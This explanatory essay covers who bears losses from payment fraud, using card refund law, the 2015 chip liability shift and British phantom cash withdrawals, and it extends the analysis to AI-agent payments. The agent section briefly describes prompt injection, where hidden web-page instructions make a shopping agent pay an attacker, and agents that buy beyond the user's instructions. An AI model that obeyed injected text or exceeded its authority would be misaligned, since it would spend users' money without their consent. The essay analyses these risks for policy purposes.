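# Who pays for fraud and harm: loss rules for banks, online platforms and AI developers

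## How the choice of who pays changes what firms build

A loss allocation rule is a law, contract or network rule that determines who bears the loss when a payment or product goes wrong. Some rules put the loss on a firm. For example, American law makes a bank refund most of what a thief charges to a customer's card. Others protect firms from loss, such as the American law that shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post. Legislators and courts are now working out which kind of rule should apply to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the debate is about what each rule would lead those companies to build.

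Loss rules are needed because the culprit usually can't be made to pay. *An examination of the fraud liability shift*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago article on payment cards, assumes that nobody will recover the money from the fraudster, so one of the innocent parties has to take the loss. If no law or contract assigns the loss, it falls on the cardholder by default.

A protective default covers users from the start, without requiring them to act, bargain or prove fault, so it gives them much more than a right to claim. Rubin (1997), in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law*, argued that the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American commercial law, offers consumers remedies but has an enforcement mechanism that leaves them badly placed to obtain those remedies.

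### The cheapest cost avoider

Until about 1960, the economic question about accident law was how best to compensate victims. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits the economist Ronald Coase and the law professor Guido Calabresi with pointing out that the law also changes how people behave before any accident happens. Calabresi's 1970 book took it as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so spending £10 to prevent a £5 loss makes things worse.

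The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. If that party bears the loss, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, so the lawmaker does not have to know which precautions are worth taking. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) recommended putting the cost on the party best placed to weigh costs against benefits and letting that party do the weighing.

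### A bank and a detection system

Suppose a bank has 1 million customers, and each year fraudsters take £200 from one customer in a hundred. That is 10,000 people losing £2 million in total. A detection system costing £600,000 a year would stop 60% of this fraud, or £1.2 million. The total cost to the bank and its customers would fall from £2 million to £1.4 million (£600,000 for the system and £800,000 of remaining fraud). The system is worth having, but whether the bank buys it depends on how much of the fraud the bank pays for.

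| Share of losses the bank bears | What the system saves the bank | Bank's gain after paying £600,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £1,200,000 | £600,000 | Buys |
| Half | £600,000 | £0 | Breaks even |
| A third | £400,000 | −£200,000 | Declines |
| None | £0 | −£600,000 | Declines |

The technology is the same in every row. Buying the system becomes worthwhile once the bank bears more than half of the loss, because the system costs half of what it saves. A system costing £300,000 would be worth buying for any bank that bore more than a quarter. A rule that puts only part of the loss on a firm will therefore lead it to build the cheaper precautions but not some more expensive ones that would also save more than they cost.

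The bank's decision depends on the share of losses it pays in practice. Suppose the law puts every loss on the bank, but each victim has to prove the bank's fault to get £200 back, and two in three give up. The bank then pays for a third of the fraud and declines the system, just as it would under a law that refunded only a third of each loss. Protective defaults are based on this reasoning.

Competition alone may not lead banks to install the system, even though a bank with no liability could charge each customer the extra 60p it costs, advertise its safety and save them £1.20 each on average. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell explained why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know the average risk of eating out but cannot tell one restaurant's risk from another's, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for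 its meals, so all of them stay careless. If diners knew each restaurant's risk, no liability rule would be needed in his model. People choosing a bank usually cannot tell how safe each one is either.

Full liability also spreads the remaining fraud losses across all customers. The bank recovers its £1.4 million by charging each customer £1.40 more. Otherwise, one customer in a hundred would lose £200. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) in retail payments, similarly contrasts card networks, which pool fraud losses, with stablecoin systems, which largely leave them with the user.

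### Negligence and strict liability

Accident law mostly uses two rules. Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose a court regards installing the detection system as reasonable care. Under negligence, the bank can pay £600,000 for the system and owe nothing more, or skip it and owe £2 million. Under strict liability, it pays a total of £1.4 million with the system and £2 million without it. The bank therefore buys the system under either rule, but the £800,000 of fraud that the system misses falls on customers under negligence and on the bank under strict liability.

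Shavell showed why that remainder matters. How carefully people do something is a separate choice from how much of it they do, which economists call the activity level. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians, and they hit more the more they drive. Under negligence alone, a careful driver owes nothing for those accidents, so she has no reason to count them when she decides whether to go out. Likewise, if careful taxi firms never pay for injured pedestrians, fares leave out the injuries, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and people take fewer rides. Under negligence, courts can hardly prevent the extra rides by asking whether a driver drove too much. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) point out in *Sharing Residual Liability* that a court can usually check how much care someone took but has trouble measuring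 what an extra trip was worth.

For the bank, the remainder is 80p per customer per year. Suppose it could sign up more customers and earn 50p a year on each, before refunds. Under strict liability it would not sign them up at that price, because each would cost it 80p a year in refunds. Under negligence it would sign them all up, and the customers would bear the 80p loss.

When a firm's victims are its own customers, however, negligence works as well as strict liability in Shavell's model if the customers judge the risk correctly. They count the 80p as part of the price, and some of them stay away. Strict liability works even if they misjudge the risk, because a customer who is sure of a refund doesn't need to know the odds. That holds only for losses that money can make good. Diners who underrate the risk of fatal food poisoning will eat out too often under either rule.

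Courts generally limit strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) argues against the requirement of uncommonness. These theoretical arguments need to be tested against accident data. Posner complains that Calabresi condemned negligence law as "absurd" without looking at how it operated. Empirical studies published after Calabresi's critique, still few when Posner wrote, support the view that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through insurance premiums.

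### Moral hazard

Customers can also prevent fraud, by guarding their passwords or checking whom they are paying, but they have less reason to bother if a refund is certain. This tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) illustrates it with a railway whose engines throw sparks onto nearby fields. If the railway must pay the market price for burnt crops, the farmer gets the same money whether the crop burns or is sold, so he plants land beside the track that he would otherwise have left bare, and more crops burn. According to Posner, workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, may have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful, though the evidence on its overall effect is unclear.

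The same worry came up when Britain's Payment Systems Regulator proposed that payment firms refund customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money. According to the regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), many firms objected that customers would stop taking care, while consumer groups expected firms to work harder at prevention. Both can be right, in which case the result depends on which effect is larger. In the worked example, a bank runs the detection system if it refunds everything but not if it refunds nothing. Careless customers would have to push attempted fraud up by three quarters, from £2 million to £3.5 million, before full refunds cost as much in total as no refunds.

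A lawmaker can also leave part of each loss with the customer. If customers bear the first £50, the bank bears £150 of every £200, the system saves the bank £900,000, and the bank still buys it. The bank would buy it if the customer's part were anything below £100. But Shavell proved that where both sides affect the risk, no liability rule alone leads both to the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss. Carbonara and colleagues review newer work showing that, contrary to what economists used to say, splitting losses need not weaken the incentive to take care when the split covers only accidents in which neither side was careless.

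### Firms that cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the bank can pay whatever it owes. A judgment-proof party is one that cannot pay the damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person would treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. For the same reason, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

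A young payment firm might have the same customers and the same fraud as the bank, but only £1 million in assets, including this year's income. Under strict liability, its bill is £2 million without the detection system and £1.4 million with it, including the system's £600,000 price. Either way it loses its whole £1 million, so it has no reason to buy the system. Under negligence, it will buy the system, because it then owes nothing further and keeps £400,000. In this example, strict liability fails for any firm worth less than £1.4 million, while negligence fails only for firms worth less than £600,000. Shavell derives the general result: the problem is milder under negligence because taking proper care ends the firm's liability, while under strict liability it only makes having to pay less likely. Strict liability therefore does better on activity levels but worse with thinly funded firms,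 which makes the choice awkward for anyone regulating an industry of start-ups.

Insurance does not fill the gap by itself. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium goes on losses they would never have paid themselves, so they may sensibly buy none. Where firms do insure, their incentive to take care depends heavily on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can tie the premium to a safety device that an inspector can check, but it will struggle to judge how well a utility trains its operators. Other remedies apply before harm occurs. Shavell (2005) studied rules that require a minimum level of assets from anyone who wants to engage in a risky activity. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists injurers' inability to pay, and the chance that they are never sued, among the factors that decide between liability and direct safety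 regulation.

### When somebody else could prevent it more cheaply

Now suppose the frauds all begin with advertisements on a social network, and the network could screen out the same 60% for £200,000. The network is then the cheapest cost avoider. A rule that puts every loss on the bank still stops the same frauds, but it does so through the bank's £600,000 system, because the network bears none of the losses and has no financial reason to screen.

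Payment firms make this argument about themselves. According to The Payments Association's *The new origin of authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, most scams in which victims approve the payment themselves now start on digital platforms, while payment providers bear the liability. The association's members would gain if platforms paid a share, so its figures need checking against other sources, but the economic point does not depend on them. Edelman (2010) had already observed in *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse* that web users suffer considerable fraud that system operators could prevent or reduce.

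Often no single party is best placed to prevent a loss. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* considers it highly unlikely that any one person or institution is in that position in card payments, where prevention takes coordinated work along the whole chain. One response is to divide responsibility by type of risk. For AI agents that act on other companies' platforms for a user, *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes the agent's provider responsible for actions outside what the user authorised, and the platform responsible for negligence in its basic login security. Calabresi and Melamed proposed that, in cases of doubt, the cost should fall on whichever party can most cheaply pay the right one to act. A bank can negotiate with a social network over the screening, which the bank's customers cannot do, and any price between £200,000 and £600,000 leaves both companies better off.

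### Why customers and banks do not bargain

Coase argued more generally that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the most productive outcome whatever the law said about liability. In his example, a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, so he gives up that money if he keeps it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size.

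By this reasoning, the table above is wrong, because customers of a bank that refunds nothing would each pay 60p for a system that saves them £1.20, and the bank would install it. The law would affect who bore the cost but not what the bank built.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", since a bargainer has to find the other party, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that they keep to it. Each customer stands to gain 60p a year from the deal, and the time spent reading the offer would be worth more than that. Customers can also freeload, a problem Calabresi and Melamed note in bargains generally, because a system that protects the whole bank also protects customers who refuse to contribute. *Private Disordering* (Levitin, 2011) concludes that the number of participants makes true Coasean bargaining impossible in payment systems. It argues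 that the most powerful party sets the card networks' private rules, and that losses often fall on whoever is least able to take their business elsewhere, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. Coase wrote in 1993, in a passage reprinted in *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem* (Schlag, 2013), that once bargaining has a cost, the law becomes one of the main things that determine how an economy performs.

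The choice of who pays may not change what firms build when a few firms already have contracts with one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to businesses, which build products on it. Making the supplier liable for accidents at those businesses raises its fees but leaves every firm's safety investment and profit unchanged. The result assumes that the supplier can easily pass the cost on, and it concerns losses shifted between two parties to the same contract. A member of the public who is injured by the product and has no contract with the supplier cannot recover the loss by charging a higher fee.

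## American card and debit payments: the bank refunds unauthorised transactions

An unauthorised payment is one that the account holder did not approve, such as a purchase with a stolen card. In the United States, two federal statutes require the bank that issued the card (the issuer) to refund nearly all of an unauthorised payment. The Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and other electronic transfers out of a consumer's bank account.

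### Mailed cards and the $50 cap

American banks spread the credit card by mailing it to people who had not applied for one. Bank of America began in 1958 by sending cards to about 60,000 residents of Fresno, California, and in late 1966 Chicago banks mailed about five million cards to compete for customers. Thieves stole cards from the mail, and people got bills for cards they had never seen. Even customers who had asked for a card were at risk, because issuers' contracts commonly held them responsible for every purchase until they reported the card missing.

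Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 to make lenders disclose what credit cost. In 1970 it added a ban on unsolicited credit cards and a $50 limit on what a cardholder could lose to unauthorised use. The banks were the cheapest cost avoiders, since they could prevent most of these thefts by not posting the cards, but Congress was trying to protect consumers and did not calculate who could prevent fraud most cheaply. The payments lawyer Duncan Douglass notes in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (2009) that lawmakers often have aims other than reducing fraud across the whole system.

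The $50 cap applies to all the unauthorised purchases together, however many there are and however late the customer notices them. She owes nothing for purchases made after she reports the loss, and the cap also applies when the thief has only the card number. If the issuer sues her, it has to prove that the use was authorised. Congress has never raised the cap, which was worth more than $400 in today's money when Congress set it. It was once a noticeable deductible, of the kind economists recommend to reduce moral hazard, but is now a token one.

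### Debit cards and the cost of reporting late

A customer who disputes a credit card charge still has the money, but a disputed debit card payment has already left her account. Congress addressed this in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, whose stated main objective is to provide individual consumer rights. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation E to carry out the Act. Under Regulation E, unlike the credit card rule, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she tells the bank.

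| When the customer reports | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the fraud | No limit on what the thief takes after the 60th day |

Suppose a woman finds out on Monday that her card is missing and calls the bank a week later. The thief took $600 by the end of Wednesday and $300 after that. She loses $50 of the $600 and all of the $300, so the bank refunds $550. If the thief had taken $1,000 after Wednesday, she would have lost $500 in total.

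The bank must meet several conditions before it can charge her even that much. It must show that it could have prevented the later losses if she had reported in time, and the statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), gives her longer to report if she was travelling or in hospital. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* adds that the bank can charge her nothing unless it has already told her what her liability would be, whom to notify and which days count as business days. If the thief used a card or code, the text of Regulation E on eCFR, the government's online rulebook, also requires that she had accepted it and that the bank had given her a way to identify herself. The theft of cards from the post influenced that last condition.

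A customer's carelessness does not increase her liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers most of Regulation E, gives the example of a customer who writes her PIN on the card.

When a customer disputes a payment, the bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money to the customer's account within those ten, and up to 90 days if the dispute concerns a new account, a foreign payment or a debit card purchase in a shop. A bank that takes longer than ten business days therefore uses its own money in the meantime. If it decides that there was no error, it can take the credit back, but for five business days it must honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without overdraft fees, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability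 Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*.

If the case goes to court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. If it can't, it has to prove that it met the conditions for charging her a share of the loss. In Britain, the burden of proof in cash machine disputes was for years on the customer.

American cheque law is less generous to customers. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank normally can't charge a customer for a cheque with a forged signature. She can lose that protection if her carelessness substantially contributed to the forgery, for example because she left a signature stamp where anyone could use it, or if she didn't check her statements promptly. If the bank was careless too, she and the bank share the loss.

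Wire transfers, which businesses use heavily, fall mostly outside Regulation E. Under the code, the customer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent order if she and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. She avoids the loss only by proving that the thief did not get access through her own staff or systems. Both rules reward careful customers and give the bank grounds to dispute a claim before it pays.

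### What the banks built

A bank has little to gain from investigating how careful a customer is with her card, so it cuts card losses mainly by stopping fraudulent payments. From the early 1990s, card issuers bought systems that score each payment for risk while the customer waits at the till, comparing it with her usual spending and known patterns of theft. HNC Software's Falcon, which used neural networks, came out in 1992 and became a standard product.

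The refund rule made such systems worth buying, as in the worked example of the bank and its detection system. It would be hard to prove that the rule caused issuers to adopt them. Computing became much cheaper over the same years, and every American issuer was under the same law, so there are no unprotected cardholders to compare.

*Clarifying liability for twenty-first-century payment fraud* (Dhameja, Jacob and Porter, 2013) reproduces the results of 2011 interviews with 32 North American financial institutions about their highest priority for fraud prevention technology. Online accounts for business customers came first, with 41%, ahead of online and mobile banking (25%), debit cards (17%), cheques (13%) and credit cards (4%). Regulation E doesn't protect businesses, so liability to the customer was clearly not the only thing that determined these priorities. Banks may have wanted to keep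 valuable clients, or may already have finished most of the work on cards.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, whose rules bind issuers and merchants, went further than the law. From 2000 they promised cardholders "zero liability", so in most cases the issuer pays even the $50 or $500 that a statute would let it charge the cardholder. Visa still listed the promise among its core rules in 2024. According to Douglass, the networks did this because people who trust cards use them more, and the networks earn money from volume. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group whose members pay the refunds, similarly credits the 1978 Act with giving consumers the confidence to move to electronic payments.

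### Merchants and fees

The statutes move the loss from the customer to the issuer, and the card networks' rules then pass part of it on to merchants. When Douglass wrote, the issuer generally took the loss if a shop had swiped the card and got a signature. An online, mail or telephone merchant generally took the loss itself, unless it had checked the billing address, sent the goods there and kept proof of delivery.

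Merchants also pay the issuer a fee on every purchase, called interchange, through their own bank. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board capped this fee for the debit cards of large banks at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with another cent for banks that met fraud prevention standards. With the extra cent, the cap on a $50 purchase is 24.5 cents. The Board included the 0.05% as an allowance for a typical issuer's fraud losses. A bank whose losses are below the allowance keeps the difference, so it still has a reason to prevent fraud. Merchants get no such allowance and have to recover their own fraud losses through their prices.

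According to the Board's surveys of large issuers, issuers bore about 60% of debit card fraud losses in 2011, merchants 38% and cardholders 2%. By 2021 merchants bore about half, issuers about 30% and cardholders about 20%, and fraud had risen as a share of spending. The growth of online shopping, where merchants usually bear the loss, explains part of the change. The cardholders' share is harder to explain, because the rules refund almost all unauthorised payments. Possible reasons include rejected claims, customers who never complain, and scams in which the victim approved the payment, which the refund rule doesn't cover.

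### Do refunds discourage prevention?

Douglass argued in 2009 that the system gave each party too little reason to prevent fraud. Cardholders knew from the networks' advertising that they would get their money back. He cited a Canadian survey in which 60% of people did not shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching, and 37% left it uncovered even when they thought somebody could see. He suggested that a larger deductible might make cardholders more careful.

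He saw the same fault between banks and merchants. A shop that didn't bear the loss had no reason to pay for better checks than a glance at the signature, and many didn't even glance. Online, merchants bore the fraud risk. Visa and Mastercard had each developed a service that asked the shopper for a password at checkout. When a payment passed this check, the risk moved to the issuer, so issuers had little reason to push their customers to enrol. Merchants who made enrolment compulsory annoyed their shoppers, and few cardholders used the service.

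The argument about cardholders is weaker. The survey shows that people are careless with PINs, but it has no comparison with people who would lose their own money, so it can't show that refunds make them careless. Victims also lose time that no refund covers. Douglass himself cites an estimate that victims of identity theft spend 40 hours on average sorting it out. He also concedes that raising cardholders' liability would probably reduce confidence and card use, and he doesn't expect any legislature to try it. In practice, he proposes only a relatively minor adjustment between issuers and merchants. Dhameja and colleagues extend the complaint to the non-bank companies that had entered payments, arguing that fraudsters often got in at points that banks did not control, though the banks might still bear the loss.

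In 2015 the networks tried something close to what Douglass had proposed.

### The chip-card liability shift of October 2015

A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, which a copied stripe can't do. British banks and shops had moved to chips about a decade before American ones. American issuers also had a reason to want chips, because they bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards in shops. But chips only help if the shop's terminal can read them, and the shops that would have had to buy the terminals bore almost none of the loss.

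On 1 October 2015 the main card networks introduced a liability shift, a rule change that moves a class of losses from one party to another. If a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the merchant's side now bore the loss. If the issuer had not put a chip on the card, or if both sides had upgraded, the issuer still paid. Merchants were not legally obliged to buy chip terminals.

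Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals was 87% lower than in September 2015. The figure leaves out merchants that had not upgraded, some of which attracted thieves who could no longer use counterfeit cards at the others. Merchants may also have upgraded because the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013 had alarmed banks and shops. But Visa had announced the liability shift in 2011, before that theft, and upgrades lagged where the networks postponed the deadline. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, originally had until 2017. The networks moved the date to 2020 and then to April 2021, and many stations waited. This is good evidence that the change in who paid for fraud led merchants to install the terminals, and it is better evidence than anyone has for the effect of the $50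 cap.

Some of the fraud then moved online, where the chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased.

Some of the rise in remote fraud may have been displaced from shops. American online sales grew by about 15% in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $3.9 billion, which leaves roughly $660 million of the increase unexplained. That is most of the $770 million by which in-person fraud fell. The calculation is crude, since remote payments include telephone orders and bills, and criminals could have been moving online anyway. It still suggests that the shift did much more to protect shops than to reduce total fraud. Online merchants, which already bore most remote losses,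 had more fraud to pay for.

### When an AI agent makes the payment

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as finding a product and buying it. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A customer who gives an agent her debit card details has given it some authority, so this definition is hard to apply when the agent goes beyond what she wanted.

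The nearest precedent for a payment by an AI agent is a card lent to a relative. A customer who lends her card is liable for everything the relative spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the relative may no longer use it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to agents and concludes that the law presumes a transfer authorised even if the agent exceeds its instructions. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of a customer who sends an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price. On the current reading, she would have no claim for an unauthorised transfer.

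That reading isn't certain, because the official commentary concerns people and nobody has established that software counts as a person for this purpose. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), also by a law firm, argues differently that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes, because Regulation E lets customers dispute "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. This route looks narrow, since in the filter case the bank moved exactly the amount that the agent ordered. For credit cards, the test is whether the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. That is wider than Regulation E's test and could leave more of an agent's purchases authorised, but cardholders also have separate rights to dispute errors on the bill.

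If a hacker steals a customer's card details from her AI agent's provider and spends the money himself, the case looks like ordinary card theft, and the bank should refund it. The case is less clear if an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page so that the agent reads them and pays him using the access the customer gave it. The bank can argue that the customer's own agent made the payment. The customer can argue that the thief initiated it without any authority from her, which seems the better argument. Neither argument had prevailed by late 2026.

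Some banks have begun changing their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Wells Fargo changed its online terms on 24 November 2026, as reported in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the terms treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Citibank's terms hold customers responsible even if their agent is hacked, as 송 (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the banks did this while building their own AI assistants.

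The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits these clauses. Customers can't sign away the rights it gives them, so a bank can't make a transfer authorised merely by saying so in its terms. If a court held that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised, the bank would owe the refund whatever the contract said. Until then, the clauses may still discourage customers from disputing such payments, because they read that the loss is theirs.

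PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the bank also blocks AI agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Refusing these payments is a natural response for an issuer that can't predict how much it will have to refund on a new kind of payment.

### What the networks and regulators had said by late 2026

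Visa's rulebook of 24 October 2026 makes the cardholder responsible for any actions of an agent's payment provider, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services to merchants. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes the rule's wording, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". In return, the agent's provider must verify the customer's identity, get her consent, put an expiry date on her instructions and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider. The rules have no separate procedure for disputes over agents, and they are hard to reconcile with zero liability, a promise about payments the cardholder did not authorise.

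Mastercard's public rules still did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them in April 2026. The company has instead addressed agents through its products. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026) reported new trust services for its Agent Pay programme in September. According to Chargeflow, one of them scores the likelihood that an agent started a payment and is being tested in the United States.

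Other companies have built limits into the payment itself. FBT Gibbons describes a token from Stripe and OpenAI that works only for one merchant and one basket total, and a Google protocol that sends the user's signed instructions with the purchase so that an agent can't quietly change them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. In the filter case, these designs would do more for the customer than a refund right because they stop the wrong purchase from going through. No one has shown a link between them and Regulation E. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes shoppers' reluctance to let an agent spend their money, which is reason enough for companies to build these limits.

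An agent can also choose a payment method with no such protection. Some agents can pay in stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. These payments settle at once and have no chargebacks, and FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers doesn't apply to them. A customer could therefore lose her right to a refund because of how the agent chose to pay.

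Regulators have mostly not addressed the question. In March, the Center for Data Innovation complained in *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed changes for agent payments, and Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to agent shopping, and that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents. But Ferguson warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

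AI agent providers have so far stayed mostly out of these arrangements. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes economic sense when an agent misreads its instructions, because the provider can see what the customer asked for and can stop the purchase, while the bank may see only what the agent spent. The banks and Visa, however, have written terms that make the customer bear the loss.

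## British cash machines: the customer had to prove the bank wrong

In the 1980s and early 1990s, an American who found a cash withdrawal on her statement that she had not made could expect a refund unless her bank proved that she had authorised it. British banks often told a customer with the same complaint that their systems could not be at fault, so she must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have used her card. To get her money back, the customer had to show what had gone wrong inside the bank's computers. These debits became known as phantom withdrawals.

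### Why a PIN protected customers less than a signature

Under the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 a forged signature has no effect, so a British bank that pays a forged cheque must refund the customer, however good the forgery and however careful the bank. In *Electronic Commerce*, a paper on who bears payment fraud under English law, Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000) note that banks could not contract out of this rule. But cash machines take no signature, so the Act did not apply to them, and the banks set the rule in their own terms and conditions.

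On paper, those terms and the industry code of practice that banks adopted in 1992 looked much like the American rules. A customer could lose no more than £50 before she reported her card missing, unless she had been "grossly negligent", a phrase that the banks' terms defined. But if the bank insisted that only the real card and PIN could have produced the withdrawal, then by its reasoning she had either colluded in it or been careless with her PIN, and the £50 limit did not protect her. The code put the burden of proof on the banks, but Anderson called it a "cosmetic change" in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), reporting that in practice banks thought it enough to state that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place.

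Bohm and colleagues had two objections to treating a PIN like a card. A customer notices when her card is missing and can limit the damage by reporting it, but if a thief uses a forged copy, the original is still in her purse, so she has nothing to report. The PIN is also a secret shared with the bank, which must be able to check it. Either the customer or the bank could leak it, but the customer bore the whole risk.

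An American court had faced the same problem in 1980, when Dorothy Judd disputed $800 of withdrawals and Citibank replied that its systems were secure. The judge refused to rule that a credible witness faces "an unmeetable burden of proof" when a machine contradicts their testimony. Anderson treats this case as the origin of the American refund rule, but Congress had passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978.

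### How the money went missing

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, began advising on disputed withdrawals in 1992, when customers sued the banks as a group. He later recalled in *Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age* (2012) that 2,000 customers had claimed £2 million from 13 institutions. The banks' lawyers persuaded the court to split the action into separate small claims. In preparing the case, Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals and went through victims' statements. He published the results as *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993).

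According to the 1994 journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, only two of the hundreds of failures that Anderson documented involved the kinds of attack that the designers of cash machine security had worried about, such as code-breaking and wiretapping. The main causes were program errors, cards stolen in the post and theft by bank staff. Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards, which worked because the bank printed the full number on every receipt. One small institution gave all its customers the same PIN because of a programming error.

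A bank clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card on a customer's account and used it to steal £8,600 in 43 withdrawals of £200. When the customer complained, the bank did not believe her. The theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. Anderson saw moral hazard on the bank's side, because staff who knew that the bank rejected complaints could steal more safely.

The banks argued that a faulty system would produce errors all over the country, whereas most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, so the customer was probably responsible. But a thief working in the local branch would also use local machines. In June 1992 a Treasury minister put the error rate at no more than two in the three million withdrawals made each day, or about 700 a year. Under pressure from the litigation, the official figure rose to one in 34,000, which is more than 30,000 a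 year. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a machine weekly for fifty years would have roughly a one in four chance of a wrong debit.

Some customers who complained were prosecuted. A police constable named Munden came home from holiday, found six withdrawals he didn't recognise and asked for his money back, and his bank had him prosecuted for attempted fraud. Evidence at his 1994 trial showed that the bank had nobody in charge of security and changed its live software as often as twice a week. The bank's technical witness had written the system twenty years earlier and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The magistrates still convicted Munden. He won his appeal after the bank refused to give his lawyers evidence about its computers, and the police, who had suspended him, took him back.

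### What the banks bought

Although American banks paid for the fraud, and so had more reason to prevent it, Anderson reported that they spent less than British banks on one kind of equipment, the hardware security module. This is a small computer in a locked case that handles PINs and encryption keys so that the bank's own programmers never see them. British banks and building societies used these modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Salesmen told Anderson that only 300 of the 1,000 or more American banks that did their own processing had installed one by late 1990.

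He concluded that the real function of the modules was "due diligence rather than security". British banks wanted evidence they could use when contesting customers' claims. American banks could get only the security benefit, which was modest because most thefts came from intercepted post and dishonest clerks. If customers bear the loss unless they can prove the system was at fault, a device that stops no fraud can still pay for itself, provided it costs less than the refunds it helps the bank refuse.

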